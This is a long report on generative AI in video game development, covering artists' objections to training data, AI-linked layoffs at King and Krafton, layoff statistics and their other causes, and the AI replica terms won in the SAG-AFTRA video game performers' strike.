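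Boothe and the unnamed developer can both be right, because they are discussing different parts of the work. The developer delegated programming so they could concentrate on design, while a concept artist who uses a generator for composition delegates part of the craft they trained for. The developer also learned to judge features over years at AAA studios, and a beginner who delegated everything from the first day wouldn't have that experience.

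### The models learned from artists without consent or pay

Most of the people whose pictures were used to train the image generators never agreed to it and received nothing in return. The European unions wrote in their manifesto that generative AI "does not create, it appropriates" (Kerr, 2026).

For people who hold this view, it doesn't matter whether players see the output. Gaider is wary even of placeholders and early prototypes, because artists haven't agreed to have "their data pillaged". The company behind the model has already used the pictures, and a studio that pays for the model rewards the company for doing so. David Szymanski, who made the horror game *Iron Lung*, isn't against AI as a whole, but he won't "hand wave" concerns about plagiarism, the environment and jobs.

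An image generator trained on artists' work can supply thousands of studios at once, including the ones that used to hire those artists. Defenders of this training usually reply that human artists also learn from other people's pictures without paying. That is true, but a student takes years to learn, can paint only so many pictures and becomes another member of the profession. The comparison therefore defends studying art better than it defends selling a substitute for artists. Even if copyright law settles what companies can legally do, people will still have to judge whether the training was fair.

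The TUC (2025), the federation of British trade unions, has proposed an opt-in rule that would require developers to get permission from makers and rights holders before training AI on their creative work. Larian's promise about in-game assets is close to this, but it doesn't cover a chatbot or image generator that someone in another department tries out for a rough version.

### What defenders say about access and older technology

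Daniel Vávra, who directed *Kingdom Come: Deliverance 2*, defended Larian and compared the outcry to people smashing steam engines in the nineteenth century. He argued that AI saves time and could let smaller teams make larger, more complex games. Techdirt's *Larian Studios The Latest To Face Backlash Over Use of AI* also defended Larian, calling it silly to pretend that the technology has no uses in games.

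Computer graphics are a closer comparison than steam engines. Steven Lisberger, the director of *Tron* (1982), recalled that the film was not nominated for an effects Oscar because the Academy thought using computers was cheating. *Jurassic Park* won that award about a decade later with computer-generated dinosaurs. Phil Tippett, an expert in animating physical models, had expected to animate those dinosaurs and said he felt extinct. He stayed on to supervise how they moved, because the computer animators needed someone who understood animals.

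This is a good argument against assuming that a new tool will ruin an art form. It's less useful against the complaints about training data and about leaving decisions to software, because the software behind *Jurassic Park* hadn't learned from millions of other people's animations, and an animator still had to decide how each dinosaur moved.

Disability gives a stronger reason for using AI. An artist with a hand injury who can draw for only an hour a day could use a generator to colour and finish sketches, and a dyslexic designer could ask a chatbot to tidy up a design document. In both cases the person has already made the important decisions, so the worries about early fixation and average output matter much less. Vincke similarly uses AI to communicate better in English, which isn't his first language. The objection to training data still applies to the injured artist's generator. A critic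 could recommend hiring an assistant instead, but a solo developer living on savings can rarely afford one. Anyone who opposes every use of AI should accept that this artist would finish fewer pictures as a result.

### What better models or licensed data would change

Licensed training data would address the complaint about consent and pay if the artists had a real choice. Using "data we own" may not guarantee that choice, because studios commonly own what their employees draw and could train a generator on it without asking them. The European unions report that some workers have had to train the models that replaced them. Vincke's promise also mentions the creators' consent, which is more important than ownership.

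A studio of Larian's size would also struggle to build a general image generator this way. If 72 artists each finished eight pictures a day, 250 days a year, they would produce about 1.4 million in ten years. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on a collection of more than two billion. Studios can tune an existing generator with far fewer pictures, but that generator has already been trained on other people's work. A small model for a narrow job, such as making variations on stone textures, is more realistic.

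Better models would help most with the objections that generated images are unreliable references and look alike. A future generator may draw a crane that could lift its load, and may follow unusual instructions instead of defaulting to familiar images such as towers at sunset. Vincke's point about competition would still apply, since rival studios could buy the same improvement.

Early fixation on a design could get worse or better as image models improve. A more convincing picture of a castle is harder to throw away, but a model that produced loose, unfinished sketches on request would avoid much of the problem.

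The loss of skill and ownership would probably get worse as the tools improved. As long as generated art needs heavy correction, studios need people who can paint. If it came out right the first time, artists would have less reason to practise and studios would have less reason to pay for that practice. The unions' manifesto doesn't mention the quality of AI output, so a better generator wouldn't answer their objections. Larian's conditions on training data wouldn't have satisfied the artist who loved working there until AI, either, because that artist's complaint was that the studio's people didn't need help coming up with ideas.

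## Job cuts at King and the AI-first policy at Krafton

Larian was hiring artists while it experimented with generative AI, but two larger companies cut staff while adopting it. King, which makes the mobile puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga*, cut about 200 jobs in 2025, and employees said that tools they had built were taking over their work. Later that year Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, declared itself an "AI-first" company, froze most of its hiring and paid employees to leave. AI probably explains only a small part of the industry's layoffs so far. Its effect on entry-level jobs looks larger but is harder to measure.

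### King

Microsoft has owned King since 2023, when it bought King's parent company, Activision Blizzard. In July 2025, during layoffs across Microsoft's games business, Bloomberg reported that King would cut around 200 jobs, which 80 Level put at roughly 10% of King's workforce.

Several people at King then spoke anonymously to MobileGamer.biz for *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools*. They said middle managers, level designers, user researchers and copywriters were losing their jobs. About 50 of the cuts were in London, where half the team behind *Farm Heroes Saga* would be laid off. "Most of level design has been wiped," said one employee, after the designers had spent months building tools to make levels more quickly. The same person said copywriters were also losing their jobs to tools they had created.

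Todd Green, who runs the *Candy Crush* franchise, told Fortune that designers would find it "extremely difficult" to update more than 18,000 levels unless AI took a first pass. GameFromScratch's *Candy Crush Developer King Announce Layoffs* reports that King had earlier described its AI as a "co-pilot" that got better the more designers used it. Puzzle levels suit automation unusually well because each is a small grid with fixed rules. Software can play a level thousands of times to estimate its difficulty, but it can't test a generated castle this way.

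Neither King nor Microsoft answered MobileGamer.biz's questions before it published the story, but managers did give staff some explanation. In an internal memo, they wrote that "our business has not been growing" and that King would have fewer layers of management. Gaming Amigos' *King Confirms 200 Job Cuts* (2025) quotes only lines about growth and bureaucracy from this memo, but presents it as confirmation that AI would replace people. In meetings, managers also said that King's crafts had become too specialised and that the company needed to merge roles.

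The employees' account is believable for level designers and copywriters, who knew what the tools could do. It fits middle managers less well, and it doesn't obviously explain why *Farm Heroes Saga* lost half its team, including some of its leaders. "Merging roles" could also be a euphemism for giving one person with AI tools the work of three. Nobody outside King can say how many of the 200 jobs were replaced by AI.

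### Krafton

On 23 October 2025, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, told employees that the company would start automating its work with AI agents, while people concentrated on creative work and difficult problems. According to Asia Business Daily's *Krafton Transforms into an "AI-First" Company*, Krafton planned to spend about 100 billion won (roughly $70 million) on a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. From 2026 it would also spend about 30 billion won a year on AI tools for staff, more than ten times as much as before. It promised to put the time and money it saved into new games.

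Less than two weeks later, the finance chief, Bae Dong-geun, told investors that Krafton had frozen hiring, except for AI staff and teams working on original games. The company then offered its Korean employees money to resign, from 6 months' salary for recent hires to 36 months' for people with more than 11 years of service, according to PC Gamer's *Krafton launches voluntary resignation program weeks after declaring its 'AI-first company' future*. Krafton was profitable at the time. PC Gamer reported a quarterly profit of 1.052 trillion won ($717 million), although Krafton's later accounts imply that this was the total for nine months.

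In January 2026, 271 people left Krafton, roughly 9% of its Korean staff and fewer than management had reportedly planned. About 2,800 remained. Inven Global's *KRAFTON Cuts 271 Jobs in January 2026* lists the departures by studio. The mobile studio RisingWings was hit hardest, losing 41 of its 143 staff, or 29%. Inven Global gives the rate as 40% because it divides the 41 who left by the 102 who stayed. ReLU Games, which specialises in games built around AI, lost nobody. The programme cost about 40 billion won, or around $100,000 per person who left.

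Krafton let every employee, regardless of rank or job, choose whether to take its offer. If it already had software doing particular jobs, it would presumably have cut those jobs, as King's employees say King did. The open offer looks more like a general attempt to shrink the payroll in the expectation that AI would make up the difference.

Before the freeze, Krafton's hiring rose from 267 people in 2023 to 416 in 2024 and 561 in 2025, according to 김 (2026), in *채용 늘린 크래프톤···'포스트 배그' 개발 속도낸다*. The company attributed the increase to the number of new games it was making. In October 2026 it began recruiting again, with its largest ever intake of entry-level staff. 문 (2026), in *크래프톤, 역대 최대 규모 'AI Native' 신입 채용…전 직군 100명 이상 선발*, reported that Krafton wanted more than 100 "AI Native" juniors and would select them partly with its own AI skills test. They will work for five months before Krafton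 decides whether to keep them. The six job categories include programming and game design, but not art.

곽 (2026) reported in *크래프톤 "AI 활용 방식 개선…API 비용 37% 줄여"* that Krafton employees' use of AI models grew 27-fold between January and the summer of 2026, and the cost more than 20-fold. Managers couldn't see which teams were spending the money, so Krafton routed all requests through one system and gave each employee a limit of $1,000 a month. Its bill for AI models fell 37% in September. If all 2,800 Korean employees used their full allowance, it would cost about 50 billion won a year, more than the 30 billion Krafton had planned.

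Krafton's business results are mixed. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 11.6% on the year before, but operating profit fell 35.5%. *NC swings to profit, Nexon beats expectations as Krafton struggles* (Nam, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker PC game revenue and higher expenses. Over nine months, however, *크래프톤 "자사주 매입 7000억은 최소…신작 5종 내년 출시"* (곽, 2026) reports that revenue rose 51% and profit 14%, both to record levels. These results don't show much about the effect of AI, because Krafton bought a Japanese advertising group in 2025, which added to its revenue, and its new game *Subnautica 2* has sold five million copies. A better test will come in 2027, when Krafton plans to release five games that it showed in 2026, which should arrive on time if AI has made its studios faster.

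### How many people have lost jobs

In GDC's November 2026 survey, 34% of respondents had lost a job to layoffs in the previous two years, up from 28% in January. The share was 39% in the US and 26% elsewhere, according to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*. Of those laid off, 54% hadn't found another job. Haddick adds that 9% had found work outside games and 4% had started their own company.

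林 reported that 68% of respondents at AAA studios said their employer had laid people off in the past year, compared with 35% at established indies and 14% at new ones.

GDC's figures almost certainly overstate how common layoffs are. Of the respondents who had lost jobs, 68% lost them in the last 12 months, or about 23% of all respondents. Always Supporting the Games Community (ASGC), a nonprofit that tracks layoffs, counted 10,977 worldwide between 1 January and 20 October 2026. If those were 23% of the workforce, the industry would employ fewer than 50,000 people, but the US alone has about twice that many game workers. ASGC surely misses some layoffs, especially small ones, but people who have just lost a job also have more reason and more time to fill in a survey about the state of the industry.

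ASGC's counts, reported in 오 (2026), *"올해만 1만명 짐 쌌다"…칼바람 속 'AI 인재'만 낚는 게임사들*, are better for tracking changes over time. The last column gives the share of GDC respondents who used generative AI at work, from the survey edition that collected its answers closest to the end of each year.

| Year | Layoffs counted by ASGC | GDC respondents using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,500 | no figure |
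| 2023 | 10,500 | 31% |
| 2024 | 15,631 | 36% |
| 2025 | 9,197 | 36% |
| 2026 (to 20 October) | 10,977 | 40% |

Game industry layoffs were already high in 2022, when few studios had any generative tools. They peaked in 2024 and then fell by 41% in 2025, while AI use stayed the same. Layoffs and AI use both rose in 2026, and ASGC expects about 13,000 layoffs by the end of the year. So few years of data can't rule out an effect from AI, but the peak came before the tools were good, which makes it harder to argue that AI is the main cause. If AI replaced all 200 people King cut, that would account for about 2% of the 2025 total.

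### What else caused the layoffs

During the pandemic, people stuck at home spent far more on games, and companies hired as if this would last. When spending fell back in 2022, they had too many employees and projects.

Rising interest rates made this worse. The US central bank raised its main rate from almost zero at the start of 2022 to more than 5% in 2023. Higher rates hurt games more than most products because games take so long to earn anything. If a game will bring in $100 million six years from now, that income is worth about $89 million today to an investor who wants a 2% annual return, but $63 million to one who wants 8%. A higher required return can therefore make a profitable project unprofitable even if nothing about the game changes.

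Cheap borrowing had also financed many mergers. Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard for $69 billion in October 2023 and cut 1,900 games jobs three months later. The Swedish group Embracer had bought dozens of studios and started closing some of them in 2023, after a $2 billion deal fell through. Merged companies often have two teams doing the same work, and they have debts to repay or shareholders to satisfy.

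Some people lose their jobs simply because their game fails or their employer cancels it. In the round of cuts that hit King, Microsoft also cancelled *Perfect Dark* and *Everwild*, both years into development. 오 reported that Electronic Arts announced it would close BioWare, the studio behind *Mass Effect*, in October 2026, as part of about 400 job cuts. BioWare's last game had reached only about half the players that Electronic Arts expected. In South Korea, Devsisters blamed a disappointing new game when it asked for voluntary departures in May 2026, and announced in the same plan that it would use AI throughout the company.

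AI can also lead to job losses without replacing anyone's work, if a company cuts staff to pay for data centres. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the year before the King layoffs, and many of its critics connect the two. Windows Central's *Xbox cut thousands of jobs, but a bigger threat to game development* reports that Xbox then announced another 3,200 cuts in July 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft would otherwise have spent the money on games. The theory looks weak for Krafton, which is returning 917 billion won to shareholders in 2026, about nine times the price of its GPU cluster, so it could have afforded the chips and kept the staff.

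Companies' stated reasons for layoffs aren't much help either. Chief executives have reason to attribute a layoff to AI efficiency when talking to investors, rather than admit that a game flopped, and to leave AI out when talking to players, who may boycott the next game. Judging by the timing and the known cases, AI's direct share of layoffs was probably close to zero until 2024 and has been small but growing since.

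### Project Genie and the share prices

On 29 January 2026, Google released Project Genie, an experimental program that turns a description or picture into a 3D world the user can walk around in for about a minute. The next day, shares in the game engine maker Unity fell more than 20%. Roblox fell more than 10%, and Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, fell around 8%.

Genie's worlds had no goals, scoring or story, and lasted only a minute. They were no threat to the next *Grand Theft Auto*, which was due that November. Investors were presumably guessing at what such a program might do in ten years, such as let people make games without Unity's engine or give players endless free worlds. Those guesses might be right, but the fall in share prices isn't evidence that they are.

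Executives have to take the guesses seriously anyway, because they often receive part of their pay in shares, and a company with a low share price finds it harder to raise money and is easier to take over. They can reassure investors by announcing an AI plan, preferably one that saves money. Staff are the largest cost a studio can cut, so it may cut jobs before anyone knows whether the tools work.

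The stock market can't fully explain these policies, though. Krafton announced its AI-first plan three months before Genie came out. Epic Games isn't listed on a stock exchange, yet its directors ordered programmers to stop writing code by hand.

### How much more a studio must make to keep its staff

Employers often argue that AI will let studios make more games rather than employ fewer people. An example with invented numbers shows how many more games they would have to make to avoid cutting jobs.

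If artists do 35% of the hours at a studio with 100 employees, and AI saves them 30% of their time but no one else any time, the studio needs 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% fewer hours to make the same game. To keep all 100 people busy, it has to make about 11.7% more (1 ÷ 0.895 = 1.117).

| Output | Artists needed | Other staff needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Same as before | 24.5 | 65 | 89.5 |
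| Up 11.7% | 27.4 | 72.6 | 100 |
| Up 42.9% | 35 | 92.9 | 127.9 |

If output rises 11.7%, the studio still employs 100 people, but it has replaced seven or eight artists with new programmers, designers and testers. Output would have to rise 42.9% for every artist to stay. So an executive could truthfully promise that AI won't reduce headcount while the art department shrinks by a fifth.

The savings may also be smaller than they look. If artists spend a third of the time they save on correcting the AI's mistakes, the net saving is 20% of their hours, and output has to rise by only 7.5% to keep total employment unchanged.

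The same kind of tool can lead to layoffs at one company and new projects at another, depending on whether the extra output would sell. Krafton had 26 new games in development in mid-2026, and its studios could plausibly use the spare hours on those. *Candy Crush* already has more than 18,000 levels and King's managers thought the business had stopped growing, so thousands of extra levels probably wouldn't bring in much more money.

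### Fewer first jobs

Layoff counts leave out people who never got hired. Studios don't have to announce that they have stopped recruiting junior artists or using freelancers.

The first widely read reports of this came from China. In April 2023 the magazine Rest of World described freelance illustrators who had earned 3,000 to 7,000 yuan for a game poster and were now being offered about a tenth of that to touch up generated images. A recruiter estimated that illustration openings had fallen by about 70% in a year, and blamed regulation and a slowing economy as well as AI. Chinese regulators had approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022.

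Respondents to GDC's survey still rarely use generative AI for final art, but too few of them are Chinese to show what happened to illustrators in China.

By 2026 Rest of World was reporting a similar squeeze on junior programmers in Turkey. The country had more than 800 game studios at its peak. Many made simple mobile games very quickly, and young people used to learn the trade at these studios. Windows Central describes a developer who left a studio that released a game every week, started his own company and found that with Claude Code he needed only two employees. According to Silicon Canals, Nazım Adaklı, who lectures on AI in games in Istanbul, described individual developers doing work that used to take several juniors.

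Not everyone in the Turkish industry sees a crisis. One interviewee in PocketGamer.biz's *State of Play* said that Türkiye hadn't had the studio closures and mass layoffs seen elsewhere, and that veterans of earlier successes were funding new companies. This is consistent with the other reports, because a country can have plenty of new two-person studios and no layoffs and still have fewer places where a graduate can get a first job.

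Krafton's new intake is the best counterexample, because Krafton is a large company that tried a hiring freeze and then decided it wanted more beginners. But 100 juniors is modest for a company that hired 561 people in 2025. Krafton also wants beginners who already use AI well, and Nexon, another large Korean publisher, has also introduced an AI skills assessment, 오 reports. Krafton's scheme has no obvious place for someone who hoped to be hired for their drawing skill.

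Studios that stop training juniors will eventually run out of experienced people, as David Gaider warned. But each studio has a reason to leave the training to others, because teaching a beginner costs money now and a competitor may hire them away in three years. AI strengthens that reason, since a senior developer with a coding agent can now do the simple tasks that used to justify a junior's salary.

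### The unions' manifesto and the employers' case

Members of IWGB Game Workers, a British union, wrote the November 2026 manifesto with groups from Ireland, Spain and Italy. They want to reduce the harm that generative AI does to game workers and "ideally eliminate" it. Their central claim about jobs is that AI companies sell their products to employers as an alternative to workers. They also say managers give AI much of the work juniors used to do.

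Much of the manifesto is about people who keep their jobs. Some studios order staff to use AI, while others set targets that nobody could meet without it, which the unions regard as the same thing. IWGB Game Workers also argue that AI makes it unclear who is responsible for mistakes, because an employer can blame the software or a worker who had no time to check the output. Proper checking takes long enough to cancel much of the benefit, so managers are tempted to skip it.

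The unions cite research in which workers sped up at first, took on more and then tired, so the productivity gains faded. This is in slight tension with the claim that AI is replacing people. If the gains don't last, a studio that cuts staff will fall behind and have to rehire. Both can be true for a while, because managers cut jobs based on early results or vendors' promises. The manifesto gives no estimate of how many jobs have been lost this way, and the public evidence for direct replacement still comes mostly from anonymous accounts like those at King.

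Employers reply that games have become too expensive to make, and that cheaper production would let studios take more risks. Krafton described AI as "a tool to expand creative possibility" in a statement about its new chief AI officer. Rod Humble, whose studio has agents write its code, told an audience in November 2026 that he had never seen a better time to be a game developer. Feld reported that Luke Dicken, formerly of Take-Two, said on the same stage that studios were wasting money by chasing every new tool, and that the industry would settle on a standard set in three to five years. If Dicken is right, some companies are reorganising their workforce around software they will soon replace.

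The employers' argument is strongest for studios that would otherwise cancel a game or close, since a cheaper game with fewer artists employs more people than no game. It's weaker for profitable companies. Krafton's promise to reinvest what it saves isn't binding.

A union contract could provide one, as the performers' contracts already do for some uses of AI. In the November survey, 80% of respondents supported unions in the industry, about the same as the 82% that Peliala.fi's *GDC* (2026) reported for January. In January, 62% of respondents said they would like to join one, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Self-funding rises among game workers as layoffs persist and union interest grows*, but interest had fallen by November. Haddick links the fall to the layoffs and the difficulty of finding new work, which make people wary of taking risks.

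King's managers had to negotiate the cuts with existing unions and with staff in several European offices, and they put off presenting the new structure until September. Many employees spent the summer not knowing whether they still had a job.

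## The actors' strike against video game companies

Performers in American video games won binding limits on generative AI in 2025, after striking against the largest companies for almost eleven months. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, represents about 160,000 actors, stunt performers, broadcasters and other performers. The contract that ended the strike, the Interactive Media Agreement, requires companies to get performers' permission and pay them before using AI copies of them in a game. It puts much weaker limits on synthetic voices that don't resemble a specific person.

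### Why game performances are easy to copy

A voice actor in a large role-playing game may record thousands of short lines alone in a soundproof booth. The studio saves each line as a separate file, matched to its text and free of music or sound effects. Building a synthetic voice requires this kind of recording. Players are also used to hearing dialogue in pieces, because the game plays each line only when something triggers it.

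In motion capture, a performer wears a suit while cameras or sensors record how each joint moves. Animators then transfer the movement to a character, such as a soldier or a troll. Players never see the performer, so they're unlikely to notice if software generates some of the character's movements instead.

Games have turned people into avatars for decades, which the law firm Davis+Gilbert thinks makes game performers especially vulnerable to AI (*SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement*, 2025). Turning performers into avatars also makes it hard to check how their performances are used. The companies told the union that they lose track of performances during development, except for voices and the scripted story scenes known as cinematics.

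### The failed talks and the Replica Studios deal

The previous contract was due to expire on 7 November 2022. The two sides extended it while they negotiated, and the extension ended on 25 September 2023, according to the interim contract that SAG-AFTRA later offered to studios.

In January 2024, while the talks continued, the union signed a separate agreement with Replica Studios, a company that makes synthetic voices for games. Replica could copy an actor's voice only with consent and for pay. Game Developer reported that Replica had to delete the copy once the project or contract ended, and that it could use recordings to train its general models for no more than three years. The deal was an experiment and lasted one year.

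Many voice actors were furious when they first heard of the agreement through the union's announcement. The union had said that affected voice performers approved the deal, but Steve Blum, one of the most prolific voice actors in games, replied on X that he knew of nobody in the community who had. Others asked why members hadn't voted. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, and Elmaleh, the head of its games committee, told members in *Replica SAG-AFTRA Agreement* that experienced game actors had helped negotiate the terms and that the committee had approved them unanimously. They added that the protections were the same ones the union wanted from the big companies.

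Their letter defends the terms better than the process, since a committee's vote isn't a vote of the members. It also doesn't address a wider worry, that consent protects the actor whose voice a company copies but not the colleagues it would otherwise have hired. If one actor agreed to play fifty minor characters through a replica, the actors who refused to license their voices would still lose the work.

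### The strike and the interim contracts

SAG-AFTRA went on strike on 26 July 2024, after more than 18 months of negotiations. The companies said the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals, with only AI unresolved. Members could no longer act, sing or license their voices for companies covered by the contract, although an older clause exempted many games already in development.

Other studios could still hire union actors if they signed one of two contracts. One was for games with smaller budgets, and the other, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement*, was the union's last offer before the strike. When talks with the big companies were about to resume that autumn, SAG-AFTRA's *Game-Makers Eagerly Sign on to Agreements* counted more than 120 games from 49 companies under the two contracts. Sarah Elmaleh argued that this showed most companies agreed with the union.

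Signing gave a studio access to professional actors during the strike, and the AI rules had little effect on a studio with no plans to copy actors, so a signature was not necessarily an endorsement of those rules. Still, the signatures make it hard to argue that the terms were unworkable, even though some were fairly strict. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* explained to members that, under the contract for smaller budgets, the buyer of a bankrupt studio's assets would need an actor's consent before using the actor's replica again.

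### What each side wanted in May 2025

In March 2025 the companies were still offering AI protection only for future recordings. By the end of April they had agreed to cover anything performed under the game contract, whenever it was recorded. The union, SAG-AFTRA, replied with a counter-proposal on 2 May and explained it clause by clause in a chart, *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025). Both sides already accepted payment by the line for generated speech. The table shows the main remaining disagreements. "Scale" is the union's minimum fee for a session.

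| Issue | Companies | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited use of a replica in one game | At least 600% of scale for three years, renewable | No such buyout |
| Real-time generation | At least 750% of scale | Same rate, but the clause expires with the contract |
| Suspending consent during a strike | Performer repays part of the fee | No repayment |
| Temporary dialogue for a game series the performer has worked on | One session fee, no consent | One session fee, with consent |
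| Replica made by prompting with a character's name | Outside the contract | Covered if identifiable as the performer |

Companies would offer the buyout of six session fees only when paying by the line would cost more. This makes it less generous than it might look, given the union's statement that most performers work fewer than about seven sessions under the contract. An actor whose replica supplied two sessions' worth of lines would get two session fees, while one whose replica supplied 40 sessions' worth would get six, 85% less than if paid by the line. The companies argued that some uses of replicas are hard to count. The union accepted this for real-time speech but pointed out that companies already track ordinary dialogue.

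Under the repayment rule, a striking actor who had already licensed a replica would have had to pay the company to stop using it during the strike. The union described the alternative as performers "scabbing a strike as their digital replica".

The union and the companies disagreed over how to protect actors whose names don't appear in a prompt. If a company asks a model for a line in the style of its own famous character, the result may sound just like the actor who created the part. The union wanted protection to depend on the output, while the companies wanted it to depend partly on the input and were willing to cover prompts that used the actor's name.

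On 9 May the companies sent what they called their final offer, which the union published as *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025). The offer apparently dropped the buyout and the repayment but kept the narrower rule on prompts. The union and the companies reached a tentative agreement on 9 June, and the strike ended at noon Los Angeles time on 11 June (LeBlanc, *Video Game Actors' Strike Might End Soon After SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Agreement*, 2025). On 9 July members ratified the contract by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to Comics Beat's *Video Game Industry Actors Pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (2025).

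### The contract's AI clauses

The contract regulates digital replicas, which are copies of particular people. A vocal replica generates dialogue that the actor never recorded, and a visual replica generates new performances in cinematics. A copy counts only if the company made it mainly from work done under the game contract and uses it in place of the performer. Ordinary editing, such as removing noise, changing the pitch or fitting a movement to a differently shaped character, doesn't count. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, which draws on the full text, explains that the older kind of AI that controls characters by fixed rules doesn't count either.

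The contract has a weaker category for copies made from other material, such as a film or a podcast interview, or by prompting a model with the performer's name. It calls these independently created digital replicas. The category covers only people who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the past three years. The company needs consent, but there is no minimum fee except for real-time speech. If the copy also draws on recordings made under the game contract, even a small amount can move it into the stronger category, and Davis+Gilbert warns that producers may struggle to tell how much is enough.

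Either kind of replica must be "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, including in the role of a character. This was a compromise. The union had wanted to cover replicas "attributable" to a performer, meaning that a work contract or other business record could show whose performance was used to make them, as SAG-AFTRA (2025) set out in March. Under the agreed test, someone has to recognise the performer in the replica. The contract doesn't define "objectively identifiable", so the two sides may well disagree about an actor whose normal speaking voice is nothing like the goblin they played. Television animation has a more protective rule, since its 2025 contract removed the requirement that a replica sound like the actor's natural voice, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025).

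Performers must give consent in writing and sign or initial it separately, so a company can't hide it in a long employment contract. The consent must include a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do. The company has to tell the performer, for example, whether the game belongs to an existing series, whether the replica will answer players live, and whether the part involves slurs or sexual content. These details matter more in games because studios often keep a project secret even from the people auditioning for it. Game performers won their first disclosure rules when their previous strike ended in 2017.

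A company generally can't ask for permission to use an actor's replica in other games when it first hires them, since the actor might agree only because they need the job. The contract makes an exception for a named series if the company describes the planned use and agrees on pay for each game. In May the union said the two sides still hadn't agreed on a definition of "franchise". Companies can also use a replica for temporary dialogue within a series without asking. An actor's consent continues after death unless they limited it. If the actor died without giving consent, the company has to ask their representative or, if it can't find one, the union.

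Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must tell the performer which characters used their replica and how it calculated the payment. The union had wanted every report to include both the number of lines and the amount paid, because it's hard to judge from either figure alone whether the pay was fair. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) says the union plans to use the reports to find companies that break the rules. But the company writes the report, and if it decides that a voice isn't identifiable as anyone, it may report nothing. The actor would then have to notice the resemblance while playing. Under the dispute procedure the two sides agreed on in May, an arbitrator can award money but can't order a company to remove a voice from a game.

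During a strike, performers' consent to generate new material lapses automatically for the games the union is striking against, and performers can suspend it for other games by written notice. Companies can keep using anything they generated earlier and can leave a real-time replica running if it was already in the game. The companies' last offer included a right to finish generating lines they had paid for before the suspension. If this right is in the final contract, a company that expected a strike could buy a large batch of lines the week before.

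### What one actor is owed

SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table* lists a basic fee of $1,102 for a four-hour voice session. The 2025 contract's first pay rise, 15.17%, brings the old fee of $956.75 to the same amount. The 3% rises of November 2025 and November 2026 bring it to about $1,169.

Suppose an actor records a video game role in two sessions. The writers then revise the story, and the studio uses a replica of the actor's voice to generate another 10,000 words. The contract counts an average of ten words as a line, so this is 1,000 lines. The actor gets one session fee for every 300 lines or part of 300, which comes to four fees.

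| Work | Session fees | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Two recording sessions | 2 | $2,338 |
| 1,000 generated lines | 4 | $4,676 |
| Total | 6 | $7,014 |

The studio pays an additional 17.5% towards health and retirement benefits. Generated lines count the same as recorded ones towards a bonus for actors who work many sessions on a game.

At these rates, the studio saves nothing on the actor's fee if a person would also have recorded about 300 lines per session. It does save on the booth and the director, and it doesn't have to bring the actor back at short notice. The replica can be cheaper when the actor normally earns twice the minimum, because four sessions in person would have cost $9,352. Such an actor can refuse consent until the company offers more, but someone looking for a first big role has less bargaining power.

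Real-time generation has a higher minimum, at least 7.5 times the session fee, or about $8,770 for the ferryman at today's rate. If 100,000 players each got 20 new replies from the ferryman, the replica would speak two million lines, and the actor would earn less than half a cent for each. At the $3.90 rate for lines generated during development, those lines would cost $7.8 million. No studio would pay that for a ferryman, so some kind of flat fee was probably unavoidable. The union originally wanted the fee paid every year but gave that up. It also worried that nobody yet knew how the technology would affect actors' work, so it asked for the clause to expire with the contract.

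### The charge over Fortnite's Darth Vader

On 16 May 2025, a week after the companies' last offer, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could talk with players. A Google language model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September. Jones's family had agreed to this. Players soon got Vader to swear, and Epic quickly changed the software to stop it.

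Three days later SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US law on unions and employers. The charge was against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that belonged to the companies' bargaining group. The union said it supported the right of performers and their estates to license replicas. But it argued that Epic, without giving it notice or bargaining over the terms, had replaced the work of the actors who had imitated Jones's Vader in earlier games.

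The new contract's replica clauses would have done little for those imitators, because the voice was recognizably Jones's, not theirs. Even Jones's own replica may have fallen outside the three-year rule because he had largely retired, and in any case his family had consented. The charge therefore rested on an employer's general duty to bargain when it changes its workers' jobs. The new clauses didn't settle the point, because the companies and the union had agreed to each keep their own position on how much work the contract must cover.

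Epic's talking Vader can still reduce the work available to actors, even though no actor could improvise with millions of players at once. Earlier games used a few hundred recorded lines, and a company that can offer a conversation has little reason to go back to hiring someone to record them. The argument over Vader resembles the Replica Studios dispute, though this time one performer's side agreed and other performers lost work.

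### Work that the contract doesn't cover

A fully synthetic voice may come from a model trained on thousands of speakers and sound like none of them. Because no individual is identifiable, nobody has to consent or be paid, so a studio could avoid the replica rules by choosing a voice that nobody recognises. By May, both sides had accepted a clause on generative AI in which the companies acknowledge that using it in place of performers could affect employment, but promise nothing further.

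Movement performers have the weakest protection. The definition of a visual replica covers scripted cinematics but not the running, climbing and fighting that fill most of a game. Performers are also much harder to recognise by their movement than by their voice. The contract adds a payment when a company reuses recorded movement in another game, at 125% of the session fee for each original session if the company pays promptly and 135% if it pays later. The union described this payment as protection against AI replacing movement performers altogether. The payment doesn't apply if the company generates movement with a model that never used their recordings.

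Actors can also lose the contract's protection through deals they make elsewhere. If a performer has licensed their voice to an AI company, a game studio can get the replica from that company without asking the performer again. Davis+Gilbert expects more producers to consider AI replicas to save money, partly because the fees for independently created replicas are negotiable.

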